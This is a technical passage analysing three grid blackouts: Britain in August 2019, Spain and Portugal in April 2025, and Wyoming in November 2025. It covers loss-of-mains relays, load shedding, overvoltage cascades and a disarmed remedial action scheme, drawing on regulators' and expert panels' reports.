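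The relay detects an island indirectly, from the voltage at the generator, rather than by monitoring the breaker. British sites commonly used one of two signs. The first is the rate of change of frequency. Generation in a new island rarely equals demand, and with so little rotating mass the frequency changes quickly. On older sites, the relay tripped the generator if the frequency changed by more than 0.125 Hz a second. The second sign, called vector shift, is a jump of the voltage forwards or backwards in its cycle, caused by the abrupt change in the generator's current when the island forms. The relay tripped the generator if the jump exceeded 6 degrees, which makes one cycle about a third of a millisecond too long or too short.

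Both signs can appear while the generator is still connected to the grid. A short circuit on a transmission line changes the flow of current over a wide area, so the voltage angle jumps across that area. National Grid ESO considers some vector-shift trips normal after lightning hits a transmission line. Losing a large power station makes frequency fall quickly across the whole grid. National Grid ESO estimated in the appendices to its report that about 8,500 MW of small generators had vector-shift relays set at 6 degrees, and about 2,000 MW had relays set at 0.125 Hz a second.

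Ofgem writes that the generators with rate-of-change relays tripped "unnecessarily", while the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee writes that this protection "worked as intended". Both descriptions are accurate. The relays tripped as designed because the frequency was changing faster than their setting allowed, but the design did not suit this event, since no island had formed.

### How close the grid was to the trigger

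The operator knew about the rate-of-change relays and tried to run the grid so that no single loss of generation would set them off. Rotating machines held about 210,000 megawatt-seconds of energy that afternoon. By the formula f₀ΔP / 2E, a sudden loss of 1,050 MW would have made frequency fall at 0.125 Hz a second.

| Sudden loss | Size (MW) | Initial fall in frequency (Hz a second) |
|---|---|---|
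| Hornsea and the steam turbine | 981 | 0.117 |
| The same, plus the vector-shift trips | 1,131 | 0.135 |

On this estimate, the vector-shift trips made frequency fall faster than the rate-of-change relays were set to allow, so one kind of loss-of-mains protection set off the other. The margins are too small to be certain, because frequency does not fall at the same rate everywhere and the losses were not quite simultaneous. Ofgem also criticised the operator's estimate of stored energy, because the part contributed by customers' own machinery was based on only eight events from 2016 and 2017.

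The grid had withstood a smaller loss on 1 July, when a cable from Belgium tripped while importing 1,000 MW in very similar conditions. The formula gives a rate of 0.124 Hz a second for that loss, just below the setting, and frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. In National Grid ESO's simulations, the reserves actually delivered on 9 August would also have kept frequency above 49.5 Hz after a 1,000 MW loss. The two large plants together lost slightly less than that in the first second, so customers would probably have kept their supply without the loss-of-mains trips, although the gas turbine's failure a minute later would have tested the reserves again.

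National Grid ESO called the near-simultaneous failure of two large plants extremely rare, and its security standard required it to plan for only one such loss at a time. But Ofgem found that the small generators' relays had also left the grid exposed to more ordinary faults. On the afternoon of 9 August, a fault on both circuits of a single line in Yorkshire would have cut off 969 MW of generation and tripped vector-shift relays nearby. About 80 MW of those trips would have been enough to take the loss past 1,050 MW. Ofgem estimated that the total would have reached at least 1,600 MW, enough to cause a similar power cut. The operator guarded against such combinations only when bad weather raised the risk or when it judged the cost worthwhile.

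More small generators tripped when frequency reached 49 Hz. The estimated loss of 200 MW is net of demand lost at the same moment, including the trains, so the lost generation may have been considerably larger. Britain had tried to fix this problem after the 2008 disturbance. From August 2010, the rules allowed small generators above 5 MW to stay connected down to 47 Hz, and owners of existing plants were supposed to change their settings where practicable. The operator later considered the remaining unmodified capacity too small to matter. Ofgem suspected that some owners had never made the change. It also received information that some power electronics had manufacturers' settings that the owners didn't know about, a problem that had affected wind farms in the Australian event.

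### Load shedding that disconnected generators

When frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the first of nine stages of load shedding operated. The distribution companies reported disconnecting 931 MW of demand, though Ofgem later put the figure at 892 MW. But frequency responded as if they had disconnected only 350 MW. National Grid ESO accounted for the difference in its model by assuming that 581 MW of small generation was lost at the same time, which would have cancelled 62 per cent of the reported reduction in demand.

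The likely cause is that load-shedding relays disconnect whole feeders, the lines that supply a district, along with any generators on them. Suppose customers on one feeder use 20 MW and solar farms on it produce 12 MW. Disconnecting the feeder reduces the load on the grid by only 8 MW. If the solar farms produce 25 MW, disconnecting the feeder cuts off the customers and makes the shortage 5 MW worse.

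This explanation is not fully proven. The 350 MW comes from a simulation, and the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee warns that simplifications in the model may affect the result. Ofgem describes its 892 MW as "net demand". If the distribution companies had already subtracted the generation on the disconnected feeders to get this figure, the missing power must have come from generators elsewhere. The committee considers load shedding the most likely cause but does not rule out another mechanism.

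The distribution companies base the size of each stage on peak demand in a cold winter. The first stage should disconnect 5 per cent of that demand in England and Wales. On 9 August the companies disconnected 3.2 per cent of national demand at the time, and the net reduction was only about 1.2 per cent. Small generators explain part of the shortfall. Some relays also did not operate, as the rules permit, because frequency fell only briefly and slightly below 48.8 Hz.

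Winter peak demand is a reasonable basis for the settings if local networks only consume power, because more demand on a feeder then always means more relief when it opens. Once generators connect, the relief also depends on the sun, the wind and the time of day, and opening a feeder can even make the shortfall worse. The nine stages together should disconnect 60 per cent of demand in England and Wales by the time frequency reaches 47.8 Hz. If every stage had fallen short by the same proportion as the first did on 9 August, the total relief would have been about 23 per cent. The real figure would depend on which feeders opened and when, but planners who rely on the nominal percentages could badly overestimate their last defence against a collapse.

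The first stage of load shedding was still enough that afternoon, and frequency rose back above 48.8 Hz within a fifth of a second. Nine seconds after load shedding began, the grid lost the second gas turbine's 187 MW, more than half of the estimated net relief from load shedding, but the control room was already calling on extra generation. Some of the generators that the operator was paying to provide reserves were on the disconnected feeders, so load shedding also reduced the reserves available for recovery.

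Some of the errors were simpler. A relay with the wrong setting disconnected 22 MW in southern Scotland at 48.8 Hz, although load shedding there should have started at 48.5 Hz. Two distribution companies in England reconnected customers before the operator had told them to, because of how they had configured their systems. All customers had power again by 17:37, 45 minutes after the lightning strike.

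### The trains that could not restart

The overhead wires stayed live on the routes where most of the stranded trains were running. But Govia Thameslink Railway, which runs commuter services through London, had new Siemens trains (Classes 700 and 717) whose software disconnected the motors within 200 milliseconds of the supply frequency falling below 49 Hz. Most other trains kept running.

According to Govia Thameslink Railway, Siemens's technical specification required the trains to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz. The lowest frequency that afternoon was 48.8 Hz, so trains that met the specification should not have stopped. Siemens had designed the response around a note in a European standard that lets trains disconnect their motors below 49 Hz, although the standard allows supply frequencies down to 47 Hz.

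The trains also failed to restart as intended. The rail regulator's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (Office of Rail and Road, 2020) quotes Siemens as saying that the motors should have restarted automatically once frequency rose above 49.5 Hz. That would have taken no more than about four minutes. Instead, the trains locked out, meaning their software kept the motors disconnected until someone reset it. Drivers could reset version 3.25 of the software by restarting the train from its battery, which took about ten minutes, but only a technician with a laptop could reset version 3.27.

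Siemens had removed the driver's reset because a driver under pressure to keep the service moving might restart a train without knowing why it had stopped. That could send power back into a damaged component and cause a fire or electrocution. The new software therefore imposed a permanent lock-out for faults that a restart could make worse, and Siemens included low supply frequency among these faults.

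That choice did not fit the hazard. The Office of Rail and Road understood that the frequency protection was there to stop the motors' electronics from interfering with signalling circuits. This risk ends when the frequency returns to normal, so an automatic restart would probably have been safe. A permanent lock-out also suits a fault on one train, which one technician can inspect, but low grid frequency affects every train with the same software at once. Govia Thameslink Railway had 17 technicians available when the trains stopped and sent out another 24 within the next hour, but they had to reach trains scattered across the network.

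Govia Thameslink Railway reported that about 60 units shut down and that technicians had to reset about half of them. But the Office of Rail and Road counted 29 locked-out trains, of which drivers restarted seven and technicians 22. In both accounts, permanent lock-outs left many trains stranded after the others had recovered, and the stranded trains blocked those behind them.

Frequency was below 49 Hz for only about half a minute, but London's St Pancras and King's Cross stations closed for several hours. Train operators cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part. The Office of Rail and Road says that full service returned within 24 hours, while the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee says that major delays continued into Sunday. An oil refinery's safety systems also shut it down when frequency dropped, and it took several weeks to resume full operation.

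Siemens began developing a software patch that would let the trains restart themselves above 49.5 Hz. Govia Thameslink Railway decided not to go back to the older software in the meantime because it feared this would leave too many trains out of service. The Office of Rail and Road asked Siemens to check every other condition that could trigger a permanent lock-out.

### Changing the relays and reviewing load shedding

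Britain was already replacing the sensitive loss-of-mains settings before the power cut. New rules in 2014 applied to generators above 5 MW, and a programme for smaller ones began in 2019. Its target for rate-of-change relays was 1 Hz a second, eight times the old setting. With the stored energy available on 9 August, it would have taken a sudden loss of 8,400 MW to reach that rate. However, a less sensitive relay may fail to detect a real island in which generation and demand are nearly equal.

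The programme paid owners to make the change. National Grid ESO's *Window One Report* records 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 MW at a cost of about £6 million, or roughly £1,400 per megawatt. National Grid ESO's *Window 5 Report* said a significant number of sites were still outstanding. The programme no longer accepts funding applications, according to SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme*. Generators of 11 kW to 50 MW connected before February 2018 had to comply by 1 September 2022. Owners must still declare whether they comply, and those who do not may face enforcement.

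*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), from National Grid ESO's successor, NESO, reports that the programme has made significant progress. NESO has since recommended lowering the minimum stored energy on the grid from 120,000 to 102,000 megawatt-seconds and buying 200 MW more of a fast reserve. At the lower level, a loss of 510 MW would trip any relay still set at 0.125 Hz a second, while a relay with the new setting would trip only at a loss of 4,080 MW. The recommendation therefore makes sense only if few generators still have the old setting. The regulator, Ofgem, updated its decision on this policy in May 2026, according to its page *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025). The annual reports came out of the 2019 power cut, and Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) requires the next one by 1 April 2027.

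The outcome of the load-shedding review is less clear. In January 2020 the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee called for a fundamental review of the scheme and promised a progress report by that March. Electricity North West, a distribution company, later ran its own project, *ENWL027*, from June 2021 to January 2023 to develop a more intelligent way of choosing which load to shed, using relays already installed at its substations. Changing the loss-of-mains settings makes load shedding less likely to be needed, but opening a feeder still disconnects the generators on it.

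## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: load shedding during a voltage rise

Shortly after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off more than 50 million people. Voltage had risen so high that power stations were disconnecting, which made frequency fall. The falling frequency triggered underfrequency load shedding in both countries, but disconnecting customers can raise a high voltage further. Idaho had the reverse problem in July 1996, when cutting demand would have supported a falling voltage but the load-shedding relays responded only to frequency.

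ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, published this final report on 20 March 2026. The panel had a technical task and assigned no liability. Some other accounts come from parties with more at stake. One is from Red Eléctrica, which was running the Spanish grid that day. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for another, the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States.

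### A narrow margin below the trip voltage

Spain had struggled with high voltage for years. According to an earlier presentation by EPRI (2025), this was because regional solar power had left the 400 kV lines very lightly loaded, so they produced more reactive power than they absorbed, and because customers' equipment was absorbing less reactive power than it used to.

Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kV, or about 1 per cent, below the level at which plants could disconnect.

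Just before the voltage rise, renewable plants in southern Spain were helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing about 2,300 MVAR of reactive power, according to figures from the final report cited in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2026). Shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid to lower the voltage, were absorbing 1,300 MVAR, and conventional power stations only 74 MVAR. More than 60 per cent of the absorption therefore came from plants that would stop absorbing as soon as their protection disconnected them.

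The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage. Conventional stations were supposed to adjust their reactive output to the voltage, but the panel found that several large ones matched the required value less than 75 per cent of the time. It did not declare them in breach. The rule dated from 2000 and set no response time, and Red Eléctrica calculated each station's performance only afterwards. EPRI puts more weight on the operator's planning. The operator had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units that day than on any earlier day in 2025, and it had not replaced one that became unavailable the night before.

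### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

Power flows on the Spanish grid oscillated about 0.63 times a second for five minutes, starting at 12:03. The panel traced this oscillation to the power electronics of a plant in southern Spain. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with generators on the Iberian Peninsula swinging against those in the rest of continental Europe about once every five seconds.

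Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations under a joint protocol. They reduced Spain's exports, reconnected transmission lines that had been out of service, and changed how the direct-current link to France was controlled. The oscillations died away, but the first two measures raised the voltage. Reducing exports left the lines carrying less power, and each reconnected line added reactive power.

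As an invented example, suppose a line's electric field produces 100 MVAR and its magnetic field absorbs 100 MVAR at full load, so the two cancel. Absorption is proportional to the square of the current, so halving the current reduces absorption to 25 MVAR and leaves a surplus of 75 MVAR.

Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, and operators disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. In one ten-minute period that day, according to EPRI, they switched 17 reactors out and five lines in, and changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link twice. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the normal European range, but many of the reactors were still disconnected.

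### The last 90 seconds

The times in the sequence below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Other details come from the Spanish government's inquiry and Power Magazine.

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 |
| Same period | Small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
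| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | Frequency falls through every stage of load shedding | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | |
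| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

Protection caused only some of the first reductions in output. Changes in market schedules can make large plants ramp down quickly, and the panel could not explain some of the losses from small plants. Meanwhile, the net load on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems were tripping on high voltage. The panel found that this increase raised the voltage on some transmission lines, because it changed the flows so that those lines carried less power.

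At 12:24, Spain was sending about 870 MW to France. As Spanish plants disconnected, the flow reversed, and Spain's net imports reached 3,807 MW at 12:33:19.6. The alternating-current lines were bringing in 4,609 MW, but the direct-current link was set to carry constant power, so it was still sending about 800 MW out of Spain. By then the difference in voltage angle between the two countries was so large that the alternating-current lines could carry no more power, and the two sides lost synchronism.

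More inertia from rotating mass would have slowed the fall in frequency. But *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia. The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem.

### Each trip raised the voltage for the next plant

An overvoltage relay disconnects a plant when the voltage near it passes a set limit. The plant then stops producing active power and absorbing reactive power. The reactive power it was absorbing becomes a surplus, which raises the voltage at neighbouring plants. The plant closest to its own limit trips next and adds to the surplus. The lost active power can also raise the voltage, because some lines then carry less power.

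At a fixed power factor pf, a plant producing P megawatts absorbs P × tan(arccos pf) megavars. At a power factor of 0.98, that is about 0.2 megavars per megawatt. The 500 MW reduction between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48 therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption before any large plant had tripped.

The plants behind the Granada transformer were producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAR, a power factor of about 0.91. When the transformer tripped, the grid lost all 165 MVAR of absorption at once. Plants running at a power factor of 0.98 would have had to cut output by more than 800 MW to have the same effect. The Badajoz plants had been absorbing another 202 MVAR when they tripped. Together with the earlier reduction in output, these trips removed about 470 MVAR of absorption in under 80 seconds.

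Most of the initial voltage rise is still hard to reproduce. Voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models account for only 3 to 4 kV of it. The models may leave out the fast behaviour of real plants and networks, or the recorded changes in output may be incomplete. How much each effect contributed to the rise is uncertain, although its direction is well established.

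Albustami and Taha tested the feedback loop on a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes (the points where lines, plants and customers connect). They adapted one area to resemble Spain, with 26 large renewable plants at fixed power factor, few conventional units and a weak connection to the rest of the grid. They then reduced the plants' output by 708 MW over 48 seconds and let the simulated relays respond. The table gives the main run and four variations.

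| Condition | Large renewable plants tripped before separation (MW) | Time of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 3,209 | 19 seconds |
| Output is not reduced | 0 | None |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 0 | None |
| A tripped plant's absorption stays on the grid | 1,782 | 55 seconds |
| Large plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | 84 seconds |

In the fourth run, a plant that tripped still lost its active power but kept absorbing reactive power. The cascade stopped after five plants, and the area separated much later, after a slow oscillation built up. This is good evidence that losing this absorption made the trips spread. The model is less useful for judging how close Spain was to safety that day, because Albustami and Taha added a reactive power surplus and placed the most exposed plant just below its trip voltage. They also had to make the links to the rest of the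 grid 15 times weaker than in the original data.

### Premature trips and permitted ones

The Granada relay was on the 220 kV side of the transformer and tripped without delay at 110 per cent of nominal voltage. The voltage on the 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, or 104.5 per cent of nominal, which an operator watching the 400 kV grid would have seen as a normal reading. The percentages differed because of the transformer's tap, the connection on its winding that sets the ratio between the two voltages. If that ratio was 5 per cent below nominal, 104.5 per cent on the 400 kV side became 110 per cent on the 220 kV side (1.045 / 0.95), ignoring the voltage drop inside the transformer.

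That relay followed its setting, but the setting was unusually sensitive. According to EPRI, most solar and wind plants connected below 400 kV tripped only after the voltage had been at 116 per cent for about a second. Granada disconnected when the voltage on the 400 kV grid was well below the level that Spanish rules required plants to withstand.

The Badajoz trips are harder to judge. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Modern Power Systems' summary of the panel's October 2025 factual report, gives a voltage of 435.4 kV at the first trip, right at the Spanish limit. But the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. When the report came out, the panel did not know why those plants had disconnected, and according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips.

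The final report found that many plants had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays had thresholds below the legal limit, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. The Spanish government's inquiry had similarly found in June 2025 that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the legal threshold, while others disconnected afterwards to protect their equipment, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by 'overvoltage' and 'chain reaction' says Spain*.

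The government's timeline helps separate the two groups. At 12:33:18.4 one site measured 443.8 kV, more than any plant on the 400 kV grid had to withstand, and the inquiry treated disconnections from then on as expected. All three large losses happened before that. This timing does not prove that every plant involved broke the rules, since the voltage behind a plant's own transformer could be much higher than on the transmission grid. In some cases the panel did not have the voltage at the connection point, where the rules apply.

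For rooftop solar systems, the question is mostly whether the requirements themselves were suitable. Their inverters, which convert solar power to alternating current, tripped after 1.5 seconds at 253 volts or 0.2 seconds at 264 volts, on a supply that is normally 230 volts. The panel recommended changing the requirements so that small systems stay connected when the voltage is briefly high, which suggests it saw the existing ones as part of the problem.

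A relay set to trip below the legal limit is likely to misoperate, and engineers can correct the setting. The trips above 440 kV were closer to a design mismatch between protecting each plant and protecting the grid. Each relay responded to a real and possibly damaging overvoltage, but disconnecting its plant removed some of the reactive power absorption that was limiting the voltage at other plants.

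### Why shedding load can raise the voltage

The Spanish scheme first disconnects the pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz. It then disconnects other customers in six stages between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz. Frequency fell past the first threshold at 12:33:20.2 and the last at 12:33:22.0, so the whole scheme triggered in less than two seconds. The pumps alone accounted for 2,037 MW.

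The peninsula really was short of generation, and reducing demand was the right response to falling frequency. But disconnecting customers also raised voltage, because less power flowed on the lines that supplied them, as had happened earlier when exports were cut, and because their motors and transformers stopped absorbing reactive power.

On the invented line described earlier, halving the current a second time would reduce absorption from 25 to about 6 MVAR and increase the surplus from 75 to 94 MVAR. The second step adds much less than the first because little absorption is left to lose, but even a small addition can matter when plants are within a few kilovolts of tripping. The effect also depends on where load is shed. Shedding it in an area that imports power reduces the load on the lines into that area, but in an exporting area it can leave more power to send out, so the lines carry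 more and absorb more.

Albustami and Taha found that disconnecting load could start an overvoltage cascade by itself. In their simulation of a 39-node test grid, losing one block of load raised the voltage at a nearby plant above its relay setting within 5 milliseconds, and eleven plants then tripped. The test grid was lightly loaded and its plants were deliberately set close to their limits, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how strong it was in Spain.

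### Four accounts of the load shedding

The Spanish government's inquiry concluded that load shedding may have contributed to the overvoltage. According to Industrial News's summary of the inquiry, the scheme acted to make up for lost generation, not to manage voltage, and it further reduced the load on the lines. The summary does not include an estimate of the size of the effect.

Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that load shedding activated correctly on the transmission grid, which means only that relays disconnected the right load at the right frequency. It also reported that it lacked enough information to assess load shedding on local networks, an important gap because most customers are on those networks.

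The panel reached the same conclusion about the transmission grid. It added that overvoltages were already widespread before load shedding began and continued during it. In its briefing, ENTSO-E says that load shedding failed to stop the blackout because of the event's "overvoltage nature". The panel had few high-speed recordings from local networks, so it is hard to know how much net demand the scheme removed. Some feeders in those networks have a function that blocks disconnection when they are sending power back to the grid. This avoids the problem seen in Britain in 2019, when load shedding disconnected small generators along with customers.

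The 2,000-node simulation is the most detailed, but it models a different grid. After the area separated, six stages of load shedding removed 6,600 MW in half a second. Voltage at the plants rose to as much as 131 per cent of normal. The ten renewable plants still running tripped, as did eight conventional units on overvoltage and one on low frequency. The simulation stopped almost immediately afterwards, with the frequency at 46.3 Hz.

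This supports the government's suspicion that load shedding and overvoltage can together cause an island to collapse. But Albustami and Taha did not run the same case without load shedding, so we cannot tell from their results whether the island would have lasted longer. The island survived in the run where the large plants had no overvoltage relays, but it had also separated more than a minute later and lost far less generation, so the two runs are not directly comparable.

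EPRI makes the broadest claim, which is that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up collapse on grids with poor voltage control. It presents this as a general observation about defence plans, not a finding about 28 April.

### Too late to save the grid or to cause its collapse

The order of events rules out load shedding as the cause of the cascade. Spain lost synchronism at 12:33:19.6, about half a second before frequency reached the first threshold for shedding pumps and a second before it reached the first threshold for shedding other customers. By then the three large generation losses had already happened and many more plants were tripping.

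The shortfall was also far too large for load shedding to cover. Once synchronism was lost, power surged back and forth across the French border. In 0.9 seconds, net flow went from 3,807 MW into Spain to 5,587 MW out of it. That swing of about 9,400 MW was more than a third of the 25,638 MW of Spanish load that the trade publication Digital Substation reports as lost in the blackout. The swing was temporary, but plants were disconnecting throughout, and the frequency was already below 48.5 Hz when the last alternating-current line to France opened.

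Load shedding may still have affected the final seconds. The government's timeline lists readings of 443.8 kV before synchronism was lost, 465 kV just after frequency passed the last threshold, and 485 kV less than a second later. These readings come from different places, and each plant trip also pushed the voltage up, so they don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from load shedding.

Load shedding probably hastened the loss of some remaining plants without changing the outcome. Without it, frequency would have fallen even faster towards 47.5 Hz, below which generators no longer had to stay connected. No published simulation of the event has tested this directly, and the missing records from local networks would make such a test difficult.

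### Reactors under manual control

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Albustami and Taha cite a figure of 2,700 MVAR for the rest, nearly six times the reactive power absorption lost through the reduction in output and the Granada and Badajoz trips. But an operator had to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor and send the command to connect it.

The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts automatically and continuously could have limited the voltage in that time. Examples are generators in voltage control, direct-current links and STATCOMs (power-electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power). In their tests on smaller grids, Albustami and Taha assumed that a manually switched reactor takes 30 seconds to connect. On that assumption, an operator who reacted at the start of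 the 38 seconds would have had the first reactor in service with eight seconds left, while many relays needed a second or less to trip.

Operators had already made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage, according to EPRI. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. EPRI says control-room software typically recalculates the risks only every five to fifteen minutes, so a rapid series of actions can leave the grid in a state that nobody has analysed. EPRI could not establish which tools Red Eléctrica's operators had or what those tools had shown them.

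Disconnecting reactors during the oscillations was reasonable because voltage was then dipping too low. The weakness was that an operator had to decide to reconnect them. An automatic controller would have reconnected them when the voltage rose past a set level. France's grid operator uses such controllers on about half of its reactors and similar equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices to switch automatically in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse.

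Automatic reactors might not have been enough in Spain. They switch in large steps, and a badly designed switching scheme can push the voltage too high or too low. In Albustami and Taha's smaller test grids, fast reactors alone could not stop two of the cascades, but small changes in the renewable plants' reactive power could. The reactors in those tests had far less capacity than Spain's idle ones, so the result is weak evidence of how many would have been needed on 28 April. The panel's simulations did show that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade.

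### Adding fast voltage changes to defence plans

Europe's defence plans were built mainly for shortages of generation. The panel judged them "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse" (quoted by Power Magazine), and recommended that operators update them to detect and respond to rapid voltage changes. The official scale for classifying incidents also did not count the overvoltage in Spain. The chapter reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that voltage there was above 110 per cent of normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds.

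A scheme for high voltage cannot simply disconnect customers, or plants that are absorbing reactive power, because either would tend to raise the voltage further. EPRI prefers adding reactors and fast voltage-control equipment, but suggests that an automatic scheme could send plants new reactive power settings or order large batteries to charge at full power. Charging adds demand, which would worsen a shortage of generation, so the scheme would have to act during the voltage rise, before many plants had tripped and frequency had begun to fall.

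Albustami and Taha propose calculating in advance which single events could set off a cascade and arming a remedial action scheme for each. In their simulated version of Spain's grid, the method flagged 46 of the 74 events it examined, including all 33 that caused further trips and at least 11 that were harmless. The calculation took 220 seconds, so operators would have to run it well before the voltage started to rise. They would also need to know the voltage at each plant's relay very precisely, a problem illustrated by the reading of 417.9 kV at Granada. In tests on smaller grids, the method could not declare any event safe when it had only measurements from the transmission side of the plants' transformers.

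The panel's other recommendations would reduce the need for last-second emergency action. It wants renewable plants to control voltage wherever possible, operators to automate shunt reactors, and Spain to keep its 400 kV grid within the usual European range. Grid operators should also check protection settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, when an overly sensitive relay causes little harm. For load shedding, the panel recommends monitoring local generation and power flows down to individual feeders, so that relays do not disconnect solar power the grid needs. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone carries them out.

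## Wyoming, November 2025: a scheme whose trip setting had been raised

At 12:43 on 13 November 2025, a PacifiCorp operator opened a 500 kV line in Wyoming for a short maintenance job. Within six seconds, about 250,000 customers in Wyoming, South Dakota, Montana and Nebraska had lost power. PacifiCorp had a remedial action scheme (RAS) that trips wind farms when that line is lost, but staff had disarmed it beforehand by raising its arming setpoint. The company's manual allowed this, and staff relied on a computer analysis that contained several errors. In the earlier events, by contrast, automatic equipment acted in conditions its designers had not foreseen.

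The main account is WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), which they wrote with PacifiCorp, the neighbouring utilities and the area's two reliability coordinators.

### The network around Aeolus

Wyoming produces about 12 times as much energy as it consumes and exports the rest over long lines. Two 500 kV lines carry wind and thermal power away from the Aeolus substation in the southeast of the state, one to Anticline, in service since 2020, and one to Clover, in Utah, in service since 2024. Anticline connects to Jim Bridger, the coal-fired station where the July 1996 disturbances began. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2021) reports that PacifiCorp built the Anticline line because the older 230 kV lines could not carry all the power from the new wind farms. The Jim Bridger RAS can now trip up to 627 MW of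 that wind generation, but it protects the lines west of the station and is separate from the scheme at Aeolus.

The Aeolus RAS responds to the sudden loss of a 500 kV line at Aeolus. If two identical lines share a flow equally and one opens, the other absorbs four times as much reactive power as before, doubling the total. The grid also loses the reactive power the open line was producing. Voltage sags, and weaker lines nearby may overload. Tripping wind farms reduces the flow and relieves both problems.

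The scheme is armed when the flow exceeds a setpoint. If monitored equipment then trips, or an operator takes it out of service, the scheme sends trip signals to generators. WECC and NERC do not give the normal setpoint or the amount of generation the scheme would have tripped that day. At 21:49, one of the reliability coordinators was still asking PacifiCorp what the arming level had been.

### A one-hour outage that started late

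PacifiCorp needed to return one shunt reactor on the Aeolus–Clover line to service and take another out. To do this, it had to disconnect the line for about an hour from 08:00. It was a normal season for such work, and seven 230 kV lines and a direct-current link in the area were already out for maintenance. Studies done the day before had found no problem.

But the staff needed at a remote substation were not due until noon, so PacifiCorp postponed the work. Forecasts had put wind generation more than 1,000 MW higher at noon than at 08:00. PacifiCorp's next-day study did not cover the later hour, and RC West, its reliability coordinator, had studied the outage only at the original time. When the switching took place, generation was about 150 per cent of the amount studied, according to WECC's *Technical Session November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026).

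The delay also made the work overlap with an outage at Miracle Mile, a substation belonging to the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency. Studies showed that the two outages together could overload a 115 kV line by 30 per cent or more. RC West calculated that PacifiCorp would have to cut about 820 MW of the 3,300 MW of wind generation. PacifiCorp delayed the cut because a telecommunications failure in Utah made it hard to replace the wind power with generation elsewhere. RC West and PacifiCorp later agreed on a first cut of 200 MW.

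At 11:56 the federal agency put its equipment back in service because of an unrelated fault. This removed the overload problem, and RC West then told PacifiCorp that it could hold off on the wind reductions. But the studies behind the 820 MW figure had concerned the 115 kV line, and nobody had yet established that voltage at Aeolus would hold at the new level of wind generation.

### Why PacifiCorp raised the setpoint

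Before the switching, PacifiCorp raised the arming setpoint above the actual flow. The scheme remained in service but was no longer armed. In the invented example of the two-line power station, this would be like raising the arming level from 500 MW to 1,000 MW while the station was producing 900 MW.

PacifiCorp wanted to keep the scheme from operating during the switching because a trip would have locked out generators, and staff would have had to reset them by hand at the station. The change was also meant to let PacifiCorp's real-time contingency analysis show how the grid would respond without help from the RAS. If the analysis found a problem, PacifiCorp would normally reduce generation in the model until the problem disappeared, then make the same reduction on the real grid before opening the line.

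WECC and NERC state that the change was consistent with PacifiCorp's RAS operating manual. The procedure is reasonable in that reducing wind output in advance is gentler than tripping wind farms in an emergency, but it makes the analysis the only safeguard. PacifiCorp ran its analysis several times with the scheme disarmed and saw no violations, so it did not reduce wind output.

The analysis had calculated that voltage at Aeolus would fall to 450 kV, low enough to count as a violation. No alarm appeared because nobody had enabled low-voltage alarms for these substations when they entered service in 2020. Someone had also set flags incorrectly for the loss of the Aeolus–Clover line and several other contingencies, so the software did not monitor them as PacifiCorp expected.

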